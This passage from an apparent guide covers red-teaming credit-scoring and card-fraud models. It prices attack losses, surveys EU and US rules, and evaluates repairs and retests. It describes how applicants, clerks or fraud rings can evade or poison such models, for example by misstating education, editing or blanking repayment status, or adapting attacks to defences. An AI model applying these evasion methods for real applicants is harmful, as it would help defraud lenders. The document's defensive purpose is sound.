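The estimate of 2,000 attempts assumes that the lender refuses 20,000 people a year and that 10% of them would lie about their education. If 5% would, the expected loss is $43,200 and the clerk becomes the more serious problem. The two findings are equally serious at 6.25%.

Sampling error doesn't change the ranking. At the ends of the 9.4% to 15.1% interval for the success rate, the loss from misstated education is about $68,000 and $109,000, both above the clerk's $54,000. The team measured the success rate but guessed how many people lie about their education, and the ranking depends on that guess. Reporting the tie point lets the owner challenge the guess, which a label such as "high" or "medium" does not.

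The 12% may also be too high for real applicants, because the search tries every answer, while an applicant has to know which lie works. The figure becomes realistic if a broker starts advising clients to answer "other".

The same formula works for faults that involve no attacker. When the repayment status arrives blank, for example, the number of attempts is the number of affected applications.

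### Expected loss and value at risk

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, takes the money calculation further by converting attacks into the risk measures that banks use. Expected loss for one loan is

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

where PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the debt lost in a default and EAD is the amount owed at that time. Value at risk at 95% is the loss that the portfolio stays within in 95% of outcomes. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5%.

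The experiment attacks a small neural network trained on credit data. It uses the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats that method in small steps. Each feature may move by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale. These are the results for PGD, with losses in notional units:

| | No attack | PGD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | −10.5% |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,841 | +5.1% |
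| Value at risk (95%) | 37,376 | 38,141 | +2.0% |
| Expected shortfall (95%) | 53,814 | 54,192 | +0.7% |

The paper describes this as heightened tail risk, but the worst outcomes hardly changed.

A more basic problem with the 5% figure is that the paper appears to take PD from the model's own predictions. If so, the expected loss is the lender's estimate, which an attack can shift without affecting what borrowers repay. If an applicant lowers her predicted risk from 34% to 29%, the expected loss on a $10,000 loan with an LGD of 70% falls from $2,380 to $2,030, although her true risk is the same and the lender will now make a bad loan. The figure probably rose in the experiment because the attack pushes every prediction towards the wrong answer, which makes the many customers who repaid look riskier, an effect no applicant would want.

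The evidence is also thin. Baviskar, an independent researcher working alone, doesn't name the dataset and says bootstrap intervals confirm the results but doesn't report the intervals. The formula for the best cut-off looks inverted. With a $7,000 loss on a default and $3,000 of profit forgone on a wrongly refused customer, it gives 70%, but the lender breaks even at a 30% chance of default. The paper leaves boosted trees to future work, and its gradient attacks would have no useful gradient to follow on them. A red team can borrow the idea of reporting losses but should not quote the paper's 5% figure.

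To calculate this properly, the team keeps each applicant's risk at its value before the manipulation, applies the cut-off to the altered rows and adds up the losses on the loans the lender would make. Repeating this with different numbers of attackers gives a distribution of yearly losses.

That distribution can change how the clerk's finding looks. Suppose that instead of a clerk helping ten accomplices every year, a corrupt clerk gets 250 applications altered in one year out of 25 before anybody notices. With the other figures unchanged, that year costs $1.35 million, and the average over all years is still $54,000. Value at risk at 95% is zero, because 96% of years pass without a loss, so a lender that looked only at that measure would see no reason to worry. Expected shortfall is $1.08 million.

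### A report that another team can repeat

A second team should be able to rerun the exercise without phoning the first. For that it needs:

- the hash of the model file, the library versions, the cut-off and the version of the input checks
- the agreed threat models and success criteria, with the date of the agreement and any later changes
- the rule for choosing rows, and the size of the population they came from
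- the feasibility constraints, the assumed prices, and the name of the expert who checked the results
- the code, settings and random seeds of every attack, including the ones that failed, with query and time limits
- for each row, the original and altered values, both scores, and whether the attack succeeded, failed or ran out of time
- the results of the baselines
- the cause, severity assumptions, owner and deadline for each finding

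The row-level file contains customer records and working instructions for fraud, so it belongs in a restricted appendix. The main report can describe the education finding without stating which answer gets people approved.

A reader can often recognise a weak red-teaming exercise from the report alone. A low success rate is almost no evidence that a boosted tree model is robust if the report lists only gradient attacks. A high success rate can also mislead, because if nobody checked feasibility, most of the successful attacks may describe customers who could not exist. For a lending model, a reader can test this by picking ten successful rows at random and asking a loan officer how an applicant could produce those values.

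A missing baseline is harder to spot but just as serious. Suppose an attack flips the decisions for 12% of applicants, and random feasible changes with the same budget flip them for 9%. Then most of the problem is that the model is erratic, and honest people who fill in the form slightly differently already get different decisions.

The worst sign in a red-teaming report is that the success criteria were written after the results. Minutes that record the criteria and are dated before the first attack are good evidence that this didn't happen. A report in which every attack worked is also suspect, since the team may have left out the ones that failed.

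### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is the most specific legal text. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Developers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs.

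Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't mention red-teaming by name. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, lists recorded robustness test reports among the evidence a company can show. A red-team report could serve as such evidence, but the guide isn't legally binding.

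Article 15 doesn't apply yet because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Under the same text, a private lender's system in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender should get legal advice on whether retraining or a new set of features would count as a significant change.

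A red-team report is out of date if it cites SR 11-7 as current US guidance on model risk for banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, which banks had followed since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

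The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but applies to other AI models, so it covers boosted trees. It isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

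The guidance's examples of testing include out-of-sample and out-of-time tests, comparisons of alternative methods and checks on data quality. None of these involves an attacker, but a red-team exercise fits well under what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to get things changed. The guidance also recommends validating vendor models and keeping documentation that tracks recommendations, responses and exceptions. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, so more guidance may follow.

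For naming findings, the most useful reference is the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It gives each class of attack a code. These are the codes that best fit some of the attacks described so far:

| Attack | NIST class | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant misstates education, without the model file | Black-box evasion | NISTAML.025 |
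| Fraud ring repays ten loans to plant a trigger | Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 |
| Applicant corrupts training data to get her own loan | Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 |
| Employee edits the model file | Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 |
| Competitor copies the model | Model extraction | NISTAML.031 |
| Outsider learns whose record was in the training data | Membership inference | NISTAML.033 |

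The taxonomy is voluntary and includes no recommendation on how much risk to accept. It leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as those caused by a blank repayment status, and its list for predictive models has no separate class for misleading explanations. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note about an error on the page that contains this list, so a team should give each class's name along with its code. NIST (2026) has circulated a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, which may eventually give red teams a more practical checklist.

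## Repairing the model and the system around it, and testing again

The cause of a fault usually suggests where to repair it, and often that is outside the model. When a billing clerk changes a customer's PAY_0 from 2 to −1, the model is right to lower the predicted risk of the row it receives. Retraining can't fix that, but requiring a second employee to approve manual edits can. These are reasonable first repairs for some of the faults described so far:

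| Cause | First repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk can edit PAY_0 | Second approval for manual edits | Slower correction of real mistakes |
| Applicants misstate their education | Verify the answer or drop the column | Cost of checks, or lost accuracy |
| A further month's delay lowers the predicted risk | Monotonic constraint | A wrong constraint creates a new fault |
| Two dollars on the bill flip many decisions | Larger leaves, or a person decides borderline cases | Lost accuracy, or staff time |
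| An attacker can send hundreds of queries | Query limit per customer | Attackers open more accounts |
| The form accepts impossible payments | Input check before scoring | A strict check turns away real customers |
| The model is unreliable in a new region | A person decides until outcomes arrive | Staff time |

Dropping columns to repair a model can also remove useful information. When Kireev and colleagues blanked every feature an attacker could alter, the home-loan model lost most of its accuracy above chance, so a lender can't drop everything an applicant might misstate.

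Verification costs less if the lender checks only the answers that decide the outcome. Suppose 2,500 applicants a year give their education as "other", 2,000 of them falsely, and checking a diploma costs $20. Checking them all costs $50,000. The lender can instead score each application twice, once with the answer given and once with the least favourable answer, and ask for a diploma only if the decision differs. If it differs for 12% of these applicants, the checks cost $6,000.

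Withdrawing the model makes sense when switching to its replacement would prevent more loss from open faults than the model saves compared with that replacement. Suppose the model saves $100,000 a year compared with the lender's old scorecard. The two findings priced earlier, misstated education and edited repayment statuses, have a combined expected loss of $140,400 a year. The scorecard also uses repayment history, so the clerk could fool it too, and going back would avoid only the $86,400 from misstated education. That is less than the model saves, so the lender should keep the model while repairing that fault.

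### A blank repayment status that scores as the best one

In Hall's model of the Taiwan customers, a blank PAY_0 gets the same score as −2, the value with the lowest predicted risk. Ten of the eleven customers whose curves he drew have a predicted risk below 30% when PAY_0 is blank, while the eleventh, the riskiest customer in the test data, has a predicted risk of 78.5%.

Hall suggests several repairs for faults in this model, including editing the finished model, injecting missing values during training, and replacing suspicious values with blanks at scoring time. The last of these would backfire on PAY_0, because any customer whose value failed a check would then get the best possible treatment. The owner has to stop blanks from getting that treatment before using them as a defence.

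**Refusing to score blanks** needs no retraining and can start the same day. The system holds any application with a blank status until the status arrives or a person decides. Two underwriters can handle 20 such applications a day, but if the billing feed fails, every application joins the queue and staff may start approving them without proper review.

To retest this repair, the tester sends a missing status in every form the system might produce, such as an empty field, the text "NULL", −999, 0 and −2. The last two are the hardest to catch because they also occur in genuine rows. The check therefore has to run where the data leave the billing system, before another program fills in the missing value.

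**Injecting missing values in training** gives the model examples of blanks to learn from. The developer erases PAY_0 in a random 10% of training rows and keeps their outcomes. Suppose the one-tree example is scaled up to 1,000 customers, of whom 200 are at least two months late, with the same default rates. The 100 erased rows include 22 defaulters. At the threshold of 1.5, the gain is 143 if the blanks go left with the less risky customers and 106 if they go right, so training still sends them left. The first tree gives them a predicted risk of 19.1%. Later trees can raise this, but on average only to about 22%, their actual default rate.

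This works if the feed loses statuses at random, because the customers with blanks are then average customers. It fails if a clerk deliberately erases only the bad statuses. In this example, 70% of the customers with blanks then default, but the model still predicts about 22%. The retest should cover both cases. The tester first erases PAY_0 at random in held-back rows and compares the average prediction with the observed default rate, then erases it only for late customers and counts how many refusals become approvals.

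**Scoring blanks cautiously** means trying every legal value of PAY_0 when it is blank and keeping the highest predicted risk. With a monotonic constraint on the column, the highest value always gives the highest risk, so one prediction is enough. If the status were blank for the 24-year-old from the stress test, who was two months late, the predicted risk would be at least 59.5% instead of 15.1%.

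A developer can build this into the model file by changing the default direction at every PAY_0 split so that blanks go right. Scores for complete rows stay the same, but the owner then has to sign the file again. The edit suits only columns in which high values mean high risk, so it would be wrong for the credit limit.

With cautious scoring, the lender refuses many good customers. When Hall set PAY_0 to its worst values for every customer, the average predicted risk of default was 55.7%, although only about 22% of customers default. The retest checks that no customer can lower their risk score by leaving PAY_0 blank, and counts how many customers who pay on time would be refused if they left it blank.

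| Repair | Accidental blank | Deliberate blank | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to score | Decision delayed | Fails if the reviewer is careful | Backlog during an outage |
| Inject blanks in training | About right on average | Still pays | Retraining |
| Score at the worst value | Often refused | Doesn't pay | Good customers refused |

For a lender, refusing to score is probably the best default. The person who decides can see the cautious score as a warning.

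### What monotonic constraints stop

XGBoost enforces a monotonic constraint while it builds each tree. At a split on the constrained feature, it rejects any threshold that would put the two leaf values in the wrong order. It then uses the midpoint of the two values as a limit on every leaf below that split. In the one-tree example, the values before the learning rate are −0.66 and 2.16, so the midpoint is 0.75. However deep the tree grows, no leaf for customers less than two months late can exceed 0.75, and no leaf for the others can be below it. The sum of the trees satisfies the constraint if every tree does.

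Monotonic constraints are useful against attackers who add harmless-looking content. Tsukerman's *Sound Logic and Monotonic AI Models* describes a monotonic model in Microsoft's Windows Defender whose monotonic features all indicate malware. Some malware authors had impersonated registered businesses to obtain trusted code-signing certificates, and a model that counts a signature as evidence that a file is safe could have passed their files. Adding a signature can't lower the score if the model uses only signs of malware. This is an outsider's account and includes no detection rates.

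Tsukerman also built a small XGBoost demonstration that shows how easily a developer can leave a gap. It uses 100,000 invented samples with ten features, five of which tend to be high in harmless samples and five in malicious ones. He trained an ordinary model and a constrained one, in which raising a malicious feature could never lower the score. Both were about 97.5% accurate on test data. When he set the harmless features of every malicious sample to their maximum, the ordinary model caught 0.01% of these samples and the constrained model 24.19%.

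Tsukerman describes the constrained model as about 2,500 times more robust, but it still missed three-quarters of the attacks. It missed them because the code leaves the five harmless features unconstrained. Raising those features can still lower the score, and they are the only ones this attack changes.

Closing the gap requires preventing the harmless features from lowering the score at all. Those features have no other use in these data, so the model would have to rely almost entirely on the five malicious features. Given the distributions Tsukerman used, a model restricted to those five can be at most about 94% accurate, while one that uses all ten can reach nearly 99%.

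He recommends combining a monotonic model with an ordinary one in most cases. The guarantee still holds if the system blocks every file the monotonic model flags. If the system averages the two scores instead, adding harmless content to a file can lower the average.

In credit scoring, a monotonicity constraint doesn't protect against a false value in a strong feature. Hall's model has a constraint on PAY_0, but falsely marking the 24-year-old as on time still puts her below the 30% cut-off. A constraint also doesn't limit how far the prediction can jump or determine which branch missing values take at a split.

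The developer should place monotonic constraints only on features for which an underwriter can justify the direction. The tester can check each constraint by raising that feature through all its thresholds for every held-out customer and confirming that the score never moves in the wrong direction.

### Choosing splits that survive manipulation

Ordinary training chooses the split that best separates the rows as they are. Robust splitting, which Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes into account that an attacker may move some rows across the threshold. For each candidate threshold, training does the following:

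1. Find the rows close enough to the threshold for the attacker to move them across.
2. Calculate the gain with those rows where they are, all on the left, all on the right, and each on the opposite side.
3. Use the lowest of the four results as the split's score.

Training then chooses the candidate with the highest score. Four placements are a shortcut, because eight movable rows already have 256 possible placements.

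Suppose a node has 20 customers, half of whom defaulted, and the model starts everybody at 50%. A split on the September bill at 20,000 dollars puts nine repayers and one defaulter below the threshold and the reverse above it. Four of the repayers are less than 500 dollars below the threshold, and four of the defaulters are less than 500 dollars above it. If an attacker can move a bill by 500 dollars, the gain formula with λ = 1 gives:

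| Placement of the eight nearby customers | Below: repaid / defaulted | Above: repaid / defaulted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 4.57 |
| All below | 9 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1.24 |
| All above | 5 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 1.24 |
| Sides swapped | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 |

The alternative is to split on PAY_0, which these attackers can't alter. This split puts seven repayers and three defaulters on one side and three repayers and seven defaulters on the other, for a gain of 1.14. Ordinary training splits on the bill instead, because that gain is higher, at 4.57. Robust splitting accounts for attackers changing the bill, which reduces the bill's gain to 0, so it splits on PAY_0.

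Robust splitting is too cautious in this case. The swap requires good customers to raise their bills to look risky, which they have no reason to do. If only defaulters move, and only downwards, the bill's lowest gain is 1.24, which is higher than PAY_0's. Splitting on the bill classifies 18 of the 20 customers correctly without an attack and 14 with one, while splitting on PAY_0 classifies 14 correctly either way. By choosing PAY_0, the symmetric rule therefore classifies four fewer customers correctly without an attack and no more with one.

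Later methods address this problem. In 2021, Yizheng Chen and colleagues used the attacker's costs to set separate limits on how far each feature can be raised and how far it can be lowered. Vos and Verwer's GROOT, from the same year, also accepts such limits, and it calculates its worst-case splitting score directly instead of trying four placements.

Robust splitting handles one split at a time, but an attacker may cross thresholds in many trees with a single change. A model trained this way therefore still needs an exact search or a certificate to show that a given decision is safe. Robust splitting also isn't a standard option in XGBoost or LightGBM, so a lender would have to maintain modified training code.

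### Retraining on attacked rows

Adversarial retraining adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. Kantchelian and colleagues did this during boosting for their digit classifier. Before adding each tree, they ran their fast greedy search on every training image, changing up to 28 pixels in each to push the current model as far as possible towards the wrong answer. They then trained the next tree on both the original and the altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 at once.

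The hardened model needed deeper trees, with up to six splits in a row instead of four. It misclassified 0.20% of test images, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, a difference of one image. It was the hardest model in the comparison to evade when the attacker wanted to change as few pixels as possible. But training against a few large changes had made it more sensitive to small ones, so it was easier to evade than the ordinary model under L1, L2 and L∞, which measure the size of the changes.

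Using this method on credit models requires care with the labels. Kantchelian and colleagues limited the changes to 28 pixels because changing that few can't turn a 2 into a 6. But if the search lowers a refused customer's debt and the developer keeps the label "defaulted", the model learns that paying off debt doesn't reduce risk. Only changes that leave the real risk the same, such as a falsely stated education level, should keep the old label.

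A simpler method is to attack the finished model once and retrain it. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used Square Attack to make altered copies of training rows, numbering 25% of the training set, and retrained on the combined data. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over increasing limits on the permitted change.

| Data and model | Square Attack index before | After | Change in ordinary accuracy |
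|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | −0.001 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.004 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | −0.007 |

For XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, the index rose by only 0.075. The retrained model also did 0.081 better against HopSkipJump, which suggests it learned to resist more than one attack. The random forest on the phishing data got worse under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey think the altered rows were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest smaller changes in such cases.

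A simpler fix than retraining may achieve much of the large gain on the phishing data, because the attack could give yes-or-no features impossible values such as 0.85. Rounding every such feature to 0 or 1 before scoring removes the change without retraining. A tester should add this step first and then measure how much retraining still helps.

### Attacks on the fields behind the features

Fraud models depend heavily on computed features, such as the number of payments a card made in the last 24 hours. If a program changes this count directly from 5 to 12, the count includes seven payments that don't exist. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, avoid this by changing only the raw fields and then updating the features that depend on them. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, at the time.

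Some features can be updated exactly when a payment changes. For example, if a card has spent $1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of $100, reducing that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Switching to another stolen card resets the card's payment count to 1. Changes to a payment's time are harder to account for, because different earlier payments then fall within each time window. For merchants with many payments, the method looks up the average value at the new time. For cards with few payments, a regression model estimates the new values. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that these models estimated badly, without significantly reducing the fraud classifier's performance.

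They set the costs after interviewing fraud experts, on a scale where making every change to the maximum extent costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number with the same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The training loop attacks 5% of the frauds in the training data, continues boosting on the altered set until performance stops improving, and then attacks the updated model. The data included about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The LightGBM model was trained on the first ten weeks of data, tuned on the next four, and tested on the last six.

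Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, because a fraud team can't investigate many more alerts than that. The ordinary model scored 0.42 and caught 58% of frauds at the 1% rate. Under the strongest attacks, it did no better than guessing. Melo and colleagues report that retraining prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks.

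Without an attack, the retrained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one. The chosen configuration had shown a drop of only about 1% during tuning, so a team that reports its tuning results may greatly understate the drop. It was largest for the models trained against the strongest attacks. Those models were also less robust to small attacks than a model trained with a budget of 30, which does not allow changing cards, so a larger training budget does not automatically make a model safer.

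The evidence comes from one private dataset, and the team used the same kinds of changes and costs in training and testing. A fraudster who found a different kind of change might do much better.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should improve the system around a model before they make the model itself robust. They compare the expected cost of mistakes in the two cases. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The two models cost the same when

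cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

Suppose the original model is 95% accurate, 1% of predictions are attacked, and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. The most accuracy the robust model can lose and still be worth using, z, is then 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, z rises to 8.7 points and the robust model is much easier to justify.

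The same reasoning applies to the education finding, which has an expected loss of $86,400 a year. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year and an ordinary mistake costs $5,000 on average. Even if a robust model eliminated the whole loss, 18 additional mistakes among those applications would cancel the benefit. Checking diplomas when the applicant's stated education decides the outcome costs $6,000 and doesn't change the model's accuracy.

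Raff and colleagues recommend that a company require a verified account before it makes a prediction, add rules that are hard to get around, and retrain often enough that a discovered attack soon stops working. A company can also investigate a random sample of predictions to estimate what share are attacks. If a sample of 300 contains none, the true share is probably below 1%, which gives the company a figure for p.

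Raff and colleagues describe a fraud in China in which attackers used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax system's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. They argue that fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key, would have reduced the risk more than a better face model.

Their argument is weakest when attackers can study the model at leisure. They accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable defences against the attack on Cylance's antivirus product, because anyone could buy the software and take it apart. They also make exceptions for governments and for banks and other financial institutions, which face constant attacks with high rewards. Many owners of boosted tree models are therefore among the exceptions.

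Two of their assumptions also fit boosted trees poorly. They estimate that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, but much of that increase is manageable for a credit model that trains in seconds. They also rate poisoning as unrealistic for an average company, partly because the company can sign its data and check who labels them, but neither control stops a fraud ring that repays ten real loans.

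It makes sense for most lenders to start with verification and input checks, run the attacks again, and use robust training only if the remaining loss is large. A card fraud team may soon need robust training, because a thief can test stolen cards all day and system checks can't verify every payment.

### The retest

The team first replays the saved attacks. The repair has failed if any of them still works. Even if none does, that may be weak evidence that the repair worked, because retraining moves the thresholds, and an attack that relied on a bill of 19,998 dollars may now need one of 19,940. The team therefore also reruns each search from the start on the repaired model.

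The searches should include new applicants as well as the original ones, since the developers may have tuned the repair on the original rows. In the earlier exercise, 60 of 500 attacks succeeded. Suppose that after the repair, ten succeed on 500 new applicants. The success rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.6%. If the agreed limit is 2%, the team can't confidently claim that the model is within it. With 500 applicants, the team could make that claim only if at most three attacks succeeded.

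An adaptive attack is one redesigned with knowledge of the defence. The team gives the attackers a full description of the repair and asks them to get around it:

| Repair | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| The system refuses blank statuses | Send 0 or −2 instead |
| An input check rejects large payments | Stay just below the limit |
| The lender drops education | Search the columns that correlate with it |
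| The lender limits queries per account | Use several accounts, or a surrogate model |
| A person reviews borderline scores | Aim for a score well past the cut-off |
| The developer retrains on attacked rows | Use other attacks, distances and budgets |

The last row matters because Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model would have looked better in every respect if they had measured only the number of changed pixels.

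Next, the team compares ordinary accuracy before and after the repair, using recent rows that nobody used for training or tuning. It should score the same customers with both models and count the disagreements. Suppose that, of 9,000 customers, 70 are classified correctly by only the old model and 50 by only the new one. The new model makes 20 more mistakes, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is approximately the square root of the number of disagreements (√120, or about 11), so a gap of 20 could still be due to chance.

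Average results can hide harm to a small group. For example, larger leaves group unusual customers with ordinary ones, and treating missing values cautiously does the most harm to customers with incomplete records. The team should repeat the segment tests and read a sample of the newly refused applications. It should also express the results in money, because Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat every row as equally important can weaken protection against attackers who target the most valuable rows.

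### Tests for every later version

A later retraining can bring a repaired fault back. To catch this, the team saves its tests as a regression suite, a set of checks that runs automatically before each release. For the Taiwan model, the suite might check that:

- no blank field gives a customer a better score than her worst legal value would
- raising PAY_0 never lowers the predicted risk
- changing education to "other" never turns a refusal into an approval without a diploma check
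- the scoring service refuses an unsigned or altered model file
- the system rejects or flags impossible payments and new category codes

These tests check rules rather than exact scores, because the scores change with every retraining. A test that requires the 24-year-old to score 59.5% would fail next month for no good reason, but comparing her score with the field left blank to her score at two months late remains a valid test.

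The developers shouldn't train on the rows in the suite, or the model may pass by fitting those rows and still have the fault on others. They also need to restrict access to the suite, since it contains customer records and instructions for fraud. They should add a test for every fault found later, including any that a real fraudster finds first.

After ordinary monthly retraining, the lender should rerun the regression suite and the automated searches. It should run a new exercise, with a new threat model, when something changes what attackers can do or gain, such as a new data supplier, an application channel for brokers, a higher maximum loan, or a service that starts returning scores instead of decisions. Unusual behaviour by applicants is another reason. If the share who give their education as "other" rises from 2% to 6% in a month, the lender should investigate that week rather than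 wait for the next scheduled exercise.
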